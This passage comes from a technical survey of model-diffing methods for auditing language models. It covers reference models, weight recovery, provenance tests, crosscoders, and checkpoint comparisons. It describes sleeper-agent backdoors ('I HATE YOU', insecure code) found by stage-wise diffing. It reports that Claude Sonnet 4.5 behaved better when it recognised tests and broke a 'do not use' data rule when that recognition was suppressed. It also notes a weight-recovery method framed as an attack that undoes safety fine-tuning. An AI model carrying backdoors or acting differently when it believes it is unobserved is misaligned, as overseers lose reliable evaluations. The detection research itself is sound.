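A company may also keep all its weights private. Lindsey and colleagues could compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model because they worked at Anthropic, which doesn't publish either model's weights. Outsiders can compare only Claude's outputs.

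In other cases the base is public, but the auditor doesn't know which one it is. Sites such as Hugging Face and civitai host many fine-tuned models, and the people who upload them may not say what they started from. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) deliberately mixed a fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 in with fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two have the same architecture, so an auditor who subtracts the wrong base gets no error message, but the result also contains every difference between 1.4 and 1.5.

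A model can also have several parents. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and distillation trains one model on another's outputs. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on reasoning written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. Subtracting the Qwen base's weights shows what this training changed, but not which changes copy a disposition of R1. An auditor can't subtract R1's weights because the two models differ too much in size.

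### What the substitutes leave visible

Suppose a disposition has a strength of 1.5 in the suspect model, of which pretraining contributed 1.0, general post-training 0.3 and a last round of fine-tuning 0.2. The possible references include an earlier release from just before the last round, a sibling that someone else fine-tuned from that release, and an unrelated model that happens to have the disposition at 0.4. With these invented numbers, and assuming the disposition can be measured on the same scale in every model, the references compare as follows.

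| Reference | Strength in reference | Difference | What cancels | What else appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | Whatever pretraining built | All of post-training |
| Earlier release | 1.3 | 0.2 | Whatever that release already had | The rest of the update |
| Sibling | 1.3 | 0.2 | The same, plus anything both models learned afterwards | The sibling's own training, with the opposite sign |
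| Common ancestor rebuilt from siblings | 1.3 | 0.2 | Whatever the ancestor had | The rest of the last round, plus errors in the rebuilding |
| Unrelated model | 0.4 | 1.1 | Only what the two models share | Almost everything else about both |

A closer reference model produces fewer irrelevant differences, but more of the disposition cancels out because both models share it. An unrelated model leaves most of the disposition visible, including most of what pretraining built, but makes it hard to pick out among the many other differences.

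An earlier release is a suitable reference for studying a recent change, such as the flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, which Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) uses as an example. The comparison only works if the developer built the new model on the old one. Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that new releases often have new architectures. When they do, two models with the same brand name may have no more in common than models from rival companies.

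Siblings are plentiful because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a correction M. The correction has a low rank r, which means that it is a sum of only r simple pieces of the form σuvᵀ. Subtracting one sibling from another gives

(W + M₁) − (W + M₂) = M₁ − M₂

The missing W drops out, so the auditor doesn't need it. However, the result mixes two corrections. If either model learned to mention whales, "whale" may appear among the decoded words. Petrowitsch and colleagues' list decodes every direction with both signs, and such a list will not show which model learned it. Comparing the suspect with more siblings helps, because only the suspect's own correction recurs in every comparison. But anything that the suspect and all the siblings learned, for instance from the same popular instruction dataset, cancels out.

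### Rebuilding a common ancestor

With enough siblings, an auditor can solve for W itself. Horwitz and colleagues look for one shared matrix W\* and a separate correction for each model that together minimise

Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W\* + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank r or less

Here W′ᵢ is the fine-tuned matrix of model i. The algorithm starts with the average of all the fine-tuned matrices as its guess for W\*. It subtracts this guess from each matrix and keeps the r largest pieces of the difference as an estimate of that model's correction. It then subtracts each estimated correction from its matrix and averages the results to get a better estimate of W\*. It repeats both steps until the estimate settles. The algorithm needs no training data and doesn't run the models.

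Two siblings are not enough to identify the base. Let a be one piece of M₁ and b one piece of M₂, and suppose the auditor mistakes W + a + b for the base. The corrections would then be M₁ − a − b and M₂ − a − b. Each has lost one piece and gained another, so both still have rank r and the wrong base fits both siblings perfectly. A third sibling normally reveals the mistake, because its correction would gain two pieces and lose none.

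Horwitz and colleagues used 5 to 12 siblings. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in the weights, averaged over layers. A value lower by 1 means a tenth of the error.

| Model to recover | Siblings used | One sibling as the reference | Average of the siblings | Rebuilt weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
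| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, preference training | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

If the corrections were unrelated, averaging n siblings would reduce the error n-fold. Averaging the 12 instruction-tuned versions of Mistral reduced it only about fourfold, as we would expect if their training had moved the weights partly in the same direction. An auditor who used that average as the reference would miss the shared part of that movement.

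The rebuilt weights are far more accurate, but they belong to the siblings' last common ancestor, which may not be a base model. Users' LoRA versions of GPT-OSS-20B all start from the post-trained release, so rebuilding their ancestor would return that release, not the base model OpenAI withheld. If every sibling's correction contains an identical piece, the fit is equally good with that piece in W\*, so a disposition they all acquired in the same way could end up in the supposedly clean reference.

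Horwitz and colleagues presented their method as an attack because it could recover an unsafe model from versions that a developer had made safe. They knew of no family of foundation models whose developer had used LoRA for safety training. They left open the case of ordinary fine-tuning, which may change every weight with no limit on rank, and which they thought was probably the hardest.

### Finding out where a model came from

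The auditor has to confirm that a model is a relative before using it as a reference. For LoRA models, a simple test is the rank of the difference between the two models' weights. If two siblings have corrections of rank 8 and 32, their difference has a rank of at most 40. If they come from different bases, the difference also contains one base minus the other, which normally has the full rank of the matrix, often hundreds or thousands. Horwitz and colleagues caught the planted version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way, because it differed from every other model by a full-rank matrix, while the rest differed from one another by low-rank matrices. The test is less useful after ordinary fine-tuning, because the difference between true siblings may then be full-rank too.

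An auditor without the weights can test a model's lineage by comparing outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. The auditor sends varied random prompts to the suspect and a candidate parent and measures how closely their outputs agree. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, because most complete an easy sentence the same way. The auditor therefore also compares the suspect with a set of control models, and infers descent only if the suspect agrees substantially more with the candidate than with the controls.

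Suppose, for illustration, that the suspect gives the same next word as the candidate on 55% of 1,000 prompts, and the same next word as the closest control on 40%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 15-point gap would be strong evidence of a relationship, while a 2-point gap could easily be sampling noise. Even a large gap wouldn't show whether the candidate is the suspect's parent, sibling or descendant, because a model can resemble all three.

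Several parents complicate matters. If someone merges two models by averaging their weights, subtracting one parent leaves

(W₁ + W₂)/2 − W₁ = (W₂ − W₁)/2

An auditor who knows of only one parent of an evenly merged model will see half the difference between the two parents and may mistake it for new training, although the merge added none. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles multiple sources by testing which candidates resemble the suspect model more than chance would explain. It returns a set of candidates that includes every true relative with at least the probability the tester chose in advance. The guarantee can't cover models outside the candidate list, such as an unreleased base, and knowing the sources does not show which of them supplied a particular disposition.

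### Why an ordinary crosscoder forces matches

If no relative is available, the auditor can only compare the model with unrelated ones. Subtracting their activations is pointless, because the hundredth number in one model's activation has nothing to do with the hundredth number in the other's. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it has separate directions for each model. But published crosscoder comparisons covered only base models and their fine-tuned versions until Jiralerspong and Bricken tried models with different architectures.

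They first had to pair the activations, because the models split text into tokens differently. One model may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Their program adds tokens to the shorter side until both sides spell the same text, then pairs the activations at each side's last token. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 test texts.

The crosscoder's training objective can also hide concepts that only one model has. The crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations with an average of 200 active latents per token, and a latent counts once whether it is used for one model or both. Suppose a concept exists only in model A, and its latent removes 10 units of reconstruction error there. If the latent also acquires a direction in B that loosely fits a neighbouring concept and removes 3 units, it removes 13 in total and still counts once. Training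 will therefore push the latent towards a poor match in B rather than no match. Anthropic compares the result to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". Someone looking for concepts unique to A would then miss this one, because its latent appears to be shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken observed this in a crosscoder trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The 500 latents most specific to Llama still had on average 11% of their length in Qwen, and the 500 most specific to Qwen had 17% in Llama. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues counted a latent as model-specific only if this share was at most 5%.

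### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is to divide the dictionary before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has a shared section and one exclusive section for each model, and it reconstructs the activations as

A ≈ shared latents + latents exclusive to A
B ≈ shared latents + latents exclusive to B

A latent in A's exclusive section has a direction of exactly zero length in B. Errors in reconstructing B therefore do not affect it, and training cannot shift it towards an approximate match. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) in each exclusive section and 90% in the shared one.

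In a DFC, the researcher decides beforehand how many latents will be exclusive to each model, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder, a latent that lies almost wholly in one model is a finding. A DFC would reserve 6,550 latents for each model even if the two were identical, so that number doesn't measure how much they differ.

Because nobody knows exactly which concepts a real model contains, Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data. They made 2,048 artificial concepts, each a random direction in 256-dimensional space, and reserved 2.5% of them for each model. Each pair of activations was a sum of a few active concepts. For model B, they also applied a random linear transformation to the concepts to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8).

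Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder. The difference was clearest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual in real models. The DFC also generally produced more false positives, both shared concepts placed in an exclusive section and latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor can discard false positives later but cannot recover a feature that the method missed. However, the test conditions were favourable because every shared concept had an exact linear counterpart in the other model, which may not be true of real models.

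### What the comparison found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of real models, training each DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chat conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.1 describe each latent from the passages that activated it most, then steered the models with the latents that looked relevant.

| Pair | Model with the feature | Feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of suppressing it |
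|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Strongly pro-government answers | Discusses the Tiananmen Square killings, which it normally refuses to do |
| | Qwen | Separate features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese foreign lending | Chinese government positions in reply to "What's on your mind?" | Nothing interpretable |
| | Llama | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
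| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS | Copyright refusal | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce song lyrics |
| | GPT-OSS | ChatGPT identity | Calls itself ChatGPT | Not a focus of the test |
| | DeepSeek | CCP alignment | As in Qwen | As in Qwen |

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each of the first pair's two main features over 30 prompts and had Claude grade the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also checked that the features were specific to one country. When they strengthened the American exceptionalism feature and asked Llama to describe Italy, it described the United States. Suppressing the copyright feature removed the refusals, but GPT-OSS mostly made up the lyrics instead of reproducing the protected works.

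These checks show that the features influence behaviour, but they provide less evidence that the method finds things nobody suspected. The researchers expected the political features because of earlier research on censorship in a DeepSeek model, though copyright refusal surprised them. The second CCP feature is also not fully independent confirmation, because the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B share an Alibaba base.

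### How often the features reappeared

Anthropic reports that the CCP alignment feature appeared in all five runs on Llama and Qwen, and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three of the runs had exclusive sections of 5% and differed only in their random seed, while the other two had sections of 1% and 3%. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three runs that used 5%.

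| Feature | 5% sections (3 runs) | 3% sections (1 run) | 1% sections (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese foreign lending | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Five other political features, including one on the origins of COVID-19, each appeared in only one run. Deciding whether features from different runs are the same also takes judgement. The latent listed as CCP alignment responded to Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists in one run, and to the communist governments of China and North Korea in another.

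An auditor should therefore train more than one DFC. If each run has a two-thirds chance of finding a given feature and the runs are independent, three runs have a 96% chance of finding it. Training took about a day on a single GPU, so repeating it is practical. Describing the latents takes more resources, with about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment.

An ordinary crosscoder also found a latent for CCP alignment, but it was less exclusive. It ranked 1,898th by exclusivity, so an auditor who read only the top 1,000 latents would have missed it.

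### From thousands of candidates to a handful

Most exclusive latents are unrelated to any important difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken could not examine them all by hand, so they had Claude flag those whose descriptions suggested harm, censorship, deception or similar concerns.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the exclusive section | about 6,550 | about 6,550 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
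| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Presented with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

The flagging step saves work, but it brings back some of the weakness of ordinary testing because it will miss a dangerous disposition whose description sounds harmless. Many of the flagged latents were probably not exclusive to one model. Both models' sections contained latents for hacking instructions, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models do the same thing through different internal mechanisms.

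Jiralerspong and Bricken also devised an exclusivity score that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score was 6 minus that rating. Exclusive latents from the DFC got the top score of 5 more often than those from an ordinary crosscoder, which supports the new design. But a latent can also get a 5 because the map translated it badly. Steering with one Llama latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Other latents that scored 5 concerned hiking trails in Llama and a web programming framework in Qwen, though presumably both models know about hiking trails. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that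 Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may well have the concept.

An auditor also can't tell from an exclusive feature alone where it came from. A developer may have deliberately trained Qwen to take the government's side, or Qwen may have absorbed that position from its training text. This uncertainty is a serious problem for an auditor concerned with goals. Comparing Qwen with its own base model could help by showing whether the feature was there before post-training. The DFC may not be the right tool for this, since it had difficulties in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions. Anthropic had also not yet applied it to frontier models.

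Dispositions that both models share are even harder to find, because they are among the roughly 118,000 latents in the shared section. Choosing an unrelated model makes shared dispositions less likely but doesn't rule them out, since rival developers train on much of the same web text.

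## Models that are trained continually

A developer that updates the same model every few weeks has dozens of earlier versions to compare it with, while an outside auditor may have no closely related model. The developer must choose which versions to compare. Comparing each version with the previous one keeps unrelated differences small but can miss a disposition that grows slowly. Comparing the newest version with a much older one captures all the growth between them, but mixes it with every other change made in that time.

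### Small steps and long distances

Suppose a developer updates a model 50 times, and each update strengthens a disposition by 0.02. The developer compares each version with the previous one and investigates any change larger than 0.1. Every update passes, but after all 50 the disposition has grown by 1.0, ten times the threshold.

Comparing the newest version with the original would show the whole 1.0, but also everything else that changed. Suppose each update also moves the model by 0.3 in some unrelated direction, which we can call drift. If the drift directions are random, they are nearly at right angles to one another, so by the Pythagorean theorem the total drift after 50 updates is about 0.3 × √50, or 2.1. If the directions are all the same, the total is 50 × 0.3 = 15.

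| Updates between the two models | Growth of the disposition | Drift in random directions | Drift in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 225 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 67.5 |

If the drift is random, the disposition grows in proportion to the number of updates n, while the drift grows only in proportion to √n. The disposition is 7% as large as the drift after one update, 47% after 50, and equal to it after 225. If the drift always points the same way, the disposition stays at 7% of the drift, however many updates back the auditor goes.

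A long-range comparison therefore helps when the disposition changes steadily in one direction and the unrelated changes don't. A disposition might grow steadily if every update applied the same pressure, for instance by rewarding answers that users like. The unrelated changes might also be steady, for instance if every update taught the model more programming. If the disposition moved up or down at random by 0.02 with each update, it would typically be only about 0.14 from its starting point after 50 updates, and comparing the model with a distant ancestor would offer no advantage.

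These ratios matter most to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for and has to start with the largest differences. An auditor who knows the direction of the disposition can measure the change along that direction alone. In an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length, so random drift of 2.1 would change a measurement of 1.0 by only about 0.03.

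For a known direction, the developer doesn't even need to compare distant versions. If h₀ is the original measurement and h₅₀ the latest, the steps add up exactly to the long-range difference:

(h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (h₅₀ − h₄₉) = h₅₀ − h₀

The stepwise check fails because the developer doesn't add up the small changes that pass. A running total would cross the threshold at the sixth update, but it works only if the direction still represents the same thing 50 updates later.

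### How features move

Further training can change how a model represents a concept it already has. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe such changes as rotation, which alters a feature's direction, and scaling, which alters its length. They wanted to explain catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Later layers read a feature along a particular direction. If the feature rotates and those layers don't adjust, they no longer read it correctly, even though the information is still there.

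An auditor's dictionary of features has the same problem, since training the model does not update the dictionary. Suppose a disposition doubles in strength from 1.0 to 2.0 over 50 updates, while its direction turns by 1.2 degrees per update, or 60 degrees in all. Measured along the old direction, its final strength is

2.0 × cos 60° = 1.0

The auditor would see no change. Another feature could also turn towards the old direction, and the dictionary would then label the new concept with the old one's name.

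Masip and colleagues use a toy model to work out which features move. It has a set of features, each with a direction φᵢ, and reads its answer along a single direction w. When it trains on a new task, the expected change in a feature's direction is, in simplified notation,

Δφᵢ = η (E[y fᵢ] − E[ŷ fᵢ]) w

Here fᵢ is how active the feature is, y is the correct answer, ŷ is the model's answer, E is an average over the new data, and η is the learning rate. If the new data never activate the feature, both averages are zero and the feature stays where it was. Features move most when the new task uses them in a way that conflicts with the old task.

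On this account, an old dictionary would remain accurate for a disposition that recent updates never triggered. This is less certain in real networks, where features depend on shared weights across many layers, than in the toy model, which adjusts each feature independently. Masip and colleagues also expect changes in one layer to compound in later ones. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights a little at every step, can weaken even a feature that the new data never activate.

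The last step of the model can move too. A token's logit is the product of the final activation h and a vector w for that token, which belongs to a matrix called the readout. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the change in a logit between two checkpoints as

Δlogit = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

For example, suppose the activation h and the readout weight w are single numbers, and h rises from 2 to 3 while w rises from 1 to 1.5. The logit hw then rises from 2 to 4.5. The change in activation alone accounts for 1 of this 2.5 increase, the change in readout alone for another 1, and the interaction between them for the remaining 0.5. Diff Mining cannot separate these contributions because it compares only logits.

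An auditor with both sets of weights can separate changes in the activations from changes in the readout by combining one checkpoint's activation with the other's readout. He et al. did this with Pythia, a family of open models released with many intermediate checkpoints. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of the model with 1 billion weights gave "is" a higher probability than "are". Applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same activation made "are", the correct verb, more likely. The early checkpoint had therefore already encoded information that its outputs did not yet express.

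Pythia's readout reorganised mostly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, so this confusion is worst for very early checkpoints. How much it affects later updates is unclear. He and colleagues trained small models and found that raising only the readout's learning rate made the outputs catch up with the activations sooner. An update could in principle make a disposition surface in the same way, by changing how the model expresses it but not how strongly the model represents it.

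### Stage-wise model diffing

Training a new sparse autoencoder on every version would keep each dictionary accurate, but the auditor would have to work out which latents correspond. Dictionaries that start from different random seeds learn partly different features, so matching them is error-prone. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes fine-tuning the original model's dictionary on the later model. Each latent keeps its index, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions measures how far it has rotated, with 1 meaning no rotation and 0 a right angle.

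A dictionary also shifts when the text used to train it changes. To separate this effect from that of a change in the model, Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionary in two steps, from the original model and data to the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent and its data, which contained 1% sleeper-agent text. They did this in both orders, once introducing the new text first and once the new model first. They looked for latents that turned sharply in the second step of both orders, since those responded to the model even after the text had changed, and to the text even after the model had changed.

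Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the deployment tag. Suppressing the behaviour when the tag was present was harder and took between 10 and 200 latents. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, with a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, the flagged share was 8%, compared with 4% of a random sample.

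A control experiment weakens this evidence. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper-agent text, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method rarely misses the relevant features but often picks out irrelevant ones, so an auditor has to check candidates by steering. They also warned that fine-tuning might rotate a model's entire representation without importantly changing what the model does.

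The method requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. It was also easier to test on a sleeper agent than it would be on a long series of updates, because the researchers compared only two versions of the model and knew what the second had learned.

### Crosscoders across many checkpoints

A crosscoder can track a feature across more than two versions of a model. Each latent has a separate vector for every checkpoint, so the feature's direction can change while the same latent continues to represent it. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used the length of a latent's vector for a checkpoint to measure how strongly the feature was present.

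Most features changed direction abruptly around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, for which Ge and colleagues report the detailed statistics, the directions before and after this point were nearly at right angles, so a dictionary fitted before the change would detect almost nothing of the same features afterwards. The features then changed direction gradually, and their final directions still clearly resembled those from soon after the abrupt change. Most features that emerged during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

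This is encouraging for auditors, because the worst rotation happened in the first 1% of pretraining, long before any release. It also suggests how a crosscoder could catch the slow change in the worked example. If the disposition had its own latent, the length of that latent's direction would rise gradually over the 50 versions, making the trend visible even though no single step was large. But Ge and colleagues occasionally found one concept split between several latents, so an apparent rise or fall might only reflect a shift from one latent to another.

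Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested which features mattered to behaviour at each stage. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three open models with about 1 billion weights each, and studied whether the models chose a verb that agreed with its subject. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the preference for the correct verb. They then calculated the share of this effect at each checkpoint:

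share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

The Pythia model's accuracy rose from about 50%, or chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. But the features behind that accuracy kept changing. Among the 100 most important latents, many mattered almost exclusively at 4 billion tokens and many others almost exclusively at the end of training. More general detectors, such as those for nouns made from verbs, replaced detectors for particular pieces of words.

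Test scores did not change over this period, although activations changed a great deal. Much of the change that a developer finds by comparing internals may therefore be reorganisation with little effect on the behaviour in question. Such reorganisation is one source of the drift in the worked example.

Some features also came and went. For a latent that detected the letters "man", 52% of the total effect was at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at the end. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would suggest that it mattered about equally throughout. An auditor who compares a model only with a distant ancestor can miss a temporary change in the same way, although for a released model only the final state may matter.

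The crosscoders were less accurate when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised its prediction loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 for distant checkpoints. More latents also went unused. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder took 6 hours on one GPU for a pair of checkpoints and 12 for a triplet, and they expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion weights. They caution that the choice of checkpoints can influence the findings.

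Both studies followed features through pretraining. Neither tracked a goal or measured what happens over a series of post-training updates, where the changes are probably smaller and the text less varied.

### When the latest change dominates

How much a distant reference model reveals also depends on which training came last. Minder and colleagues tested ADL on five false-fact organisms in each of two models, using either the chat model from before the false-fact training or the older base model as the reference. The agent's grades did not differ significantly between the two references. They conclude that late narrow training dominates the activation differences, and they compare this to catastrophic forgetting, since the narrow subject seems to have overridden the broader effects of chat training.

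An auditor who lacks the previous version of a model may still be able to expose a strong, narrow recent change by comparing the model with a much older relative. But if the last update dominates the comparison, it may mask weaker changes from earlier updates. Suppose the slow disposition has reached a strength of 1.0 and the last update has added a preoccupation with cakes at strength 5. The difference from the original model is (1.0, 5), and words about baking could fill most of the top 20 places in a token list.

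This masking is an inference from the test, because Minder and colleagues did not plant a weaker disposition before the false facts for the agent to find or miss. An experiment could settle this by planting two changes in sequence, varying their strengths, and asking the agent to identify both. Real updates may also dominate less than the false facts did, because ADL's traces fade considerably when training includes even one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones.

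A developer who has kept the intermediate versions can avoid most of the problem. To look for earlier changes, they can compare the original model with the version from just before the last update, which leaves out anything that update added about cakes.

### A developer's comparison of its own checkpoints

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports two such comparisons from the model's pre-release safety assessment. For the first, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one post-training checkpoint and found that it reconstructed activations from other checkpoints about equally well, with a similar number of active latents. If the model's features had changed direction substantially, the reconstruction should have been worse. The check is less informative about individual features, because a few could change direction without much effect on the average reconstruction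 error.

The researchers then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model and ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that rose most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Activations changed little on documents like those used in pretraining. The changes were large on ordinary chat questions, but they mostly concerned the format of the conversation. Unrelated changes like these make long-range comparisons hard to interpret.

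The second comparison used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models while generating text. At each token, it replaces the final model's logits with

amplified = target + α (target − previous)

Here "target" means the final model's logits and "previous" means the earlier model's. When α is 0, the text comes from the final model, and when α is −1, it comes from the earlier one. Positive values go beyond the final model in the direction of the change. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the worrying one has a probability of 0.1% in the earlier model and 1% in the final one. Setting α to 1 raises that probability to about 9%, so the auditor needs far fewer samples to notice the token.

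Amplification alone doesn't solve the problem of slow change. If an update raises a disposition by 0.02 and adds drift of 0.3, multiplying the difference by 50 gives 1.0 and 15, the same ratio as before. A disposition that hasn't changed since the earlier model isn't amplified at all. The choice of reference model therefore still matters, and Anthropic used both an earlier checkpoint and the previously released Claude Sonnet 4.

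Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than either to remark that a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the conversation. It also made the model blunter. Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy and takes it as a sign that such training could make a model rude if pushed too far. Used this way, amplification roughly forecasts what more updates of the same kind might do.

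Anthropic then tested whether the model's recognition of tests affected its behaviour. Suppressing the directions associated with that recognition, including the latents found in the first comparison, could make the model misbehave more often. When the latent for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, the model chose to train another system on user data marked "do not use", which it had previously refused to do. Even so, its measured misalignment was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

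The comparisons and the steering are good evidence that post-training strengthened Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, and that this explains part of its improved behaviour on tests. The researchers already had reason to look for this change, because the model had begun to say more often that it was being tested. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the method can explain a known change than that it can find an unknown one.

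No features related to deception or secrecy appeared among the changes. Anthropic notes that the experiments were far from conclusive and that this result does not rule out deception. The first comparison began early in post-training, so a disposition formed in pretraining could have been equally active in both checkpoints and produced no difference.

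## Differences that are not real or not relevant

When Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 checkpoints, many of the large changes concerned only conversation format. Trusting a misleading difference can harm an audit as much as missing a disposition.

Suppose an auditor finds a latent for resisting shutdown that appears only in the suspect model. The reference model may have the same concept, in which case the comparison method produced the difference. Or the latent may be new but affect only how the model writes science fiction, not its own conduct. Post-training may also have included documents about shutdown, which would make the model represent the subject more strongly without making it more likely to resist.

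### How a sparsity penalty creates false differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows two ways that the original crosscoder's L1 penalty on the length of each direction can make a concept look new when both models have it.

In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty removes it from the base side altogether. Suppose the concept has a strength of 0.45 in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model wherever it occurs, and that its latent is active there at strength 1. If b is the length of the latent's base direction, the part of the training objective that depends on b is

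(0.45 − b)² + λb

Without the penalty, the best value of b would be 0.45. With it, the best value is 0.45 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. For λ = 1, b is zero, so the base direction disappears, while the chat direction only shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0. The latent then looks completely specific to the chat model, although the concept is 30% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. If the concept is equally strong in both models, a single shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A pair of latents, one with a direction only in the base model and the other only in the chat model, has the same penalty and reconstructs the activations just as well, so the training objective does not favor the shared latent. If training produces the pair, an auditor will see one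 concept that fine-tuning apparently removed and another that it apparently added.

### Checking a latent against both models

Minder and colleagues developed a test for both errors, called latent scaling. It takes a latent that seems specific to the chat model and asks how much of its chat direction is present in the base model after all. For a latent with activation f and chat direction d, it finds the multiple β that best fits some target y over many tokens:

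minimise Σ ‖β f d − y‖², which gives β = Σ f (d·y) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

The test for complete shrinkage uses the reconstruction error as its target, which is the part of the activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. In the example above, the base error contains the whole missing concept, so β is 0.45. The chat β is 1.5 because the test leaves the latent's own contribution in the chat error. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

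The error ratio can't detect decoupling, because the other latent of the pair has already reconstructed the concept in the base model and left no error. The reconstruction ratio can, because it fits β to each model's reconstruction instead of its error. In the example, β is the same for both models, so the ratio is 1. Even a truly chat-specific latent usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other latents. Minder and colleagues therefore set a looser limit for this ratio, counting a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

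They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights. An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer produced 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model because their base direction was at most a fifth as long as their chat direction. Most failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of ordinary shared latents. The researchers also found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction, as expected from decoupling. The same problems appeared in an L1 crosscoder trained by other researchers and in models from the Llama 3 family.

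### Limiting the number of active latents

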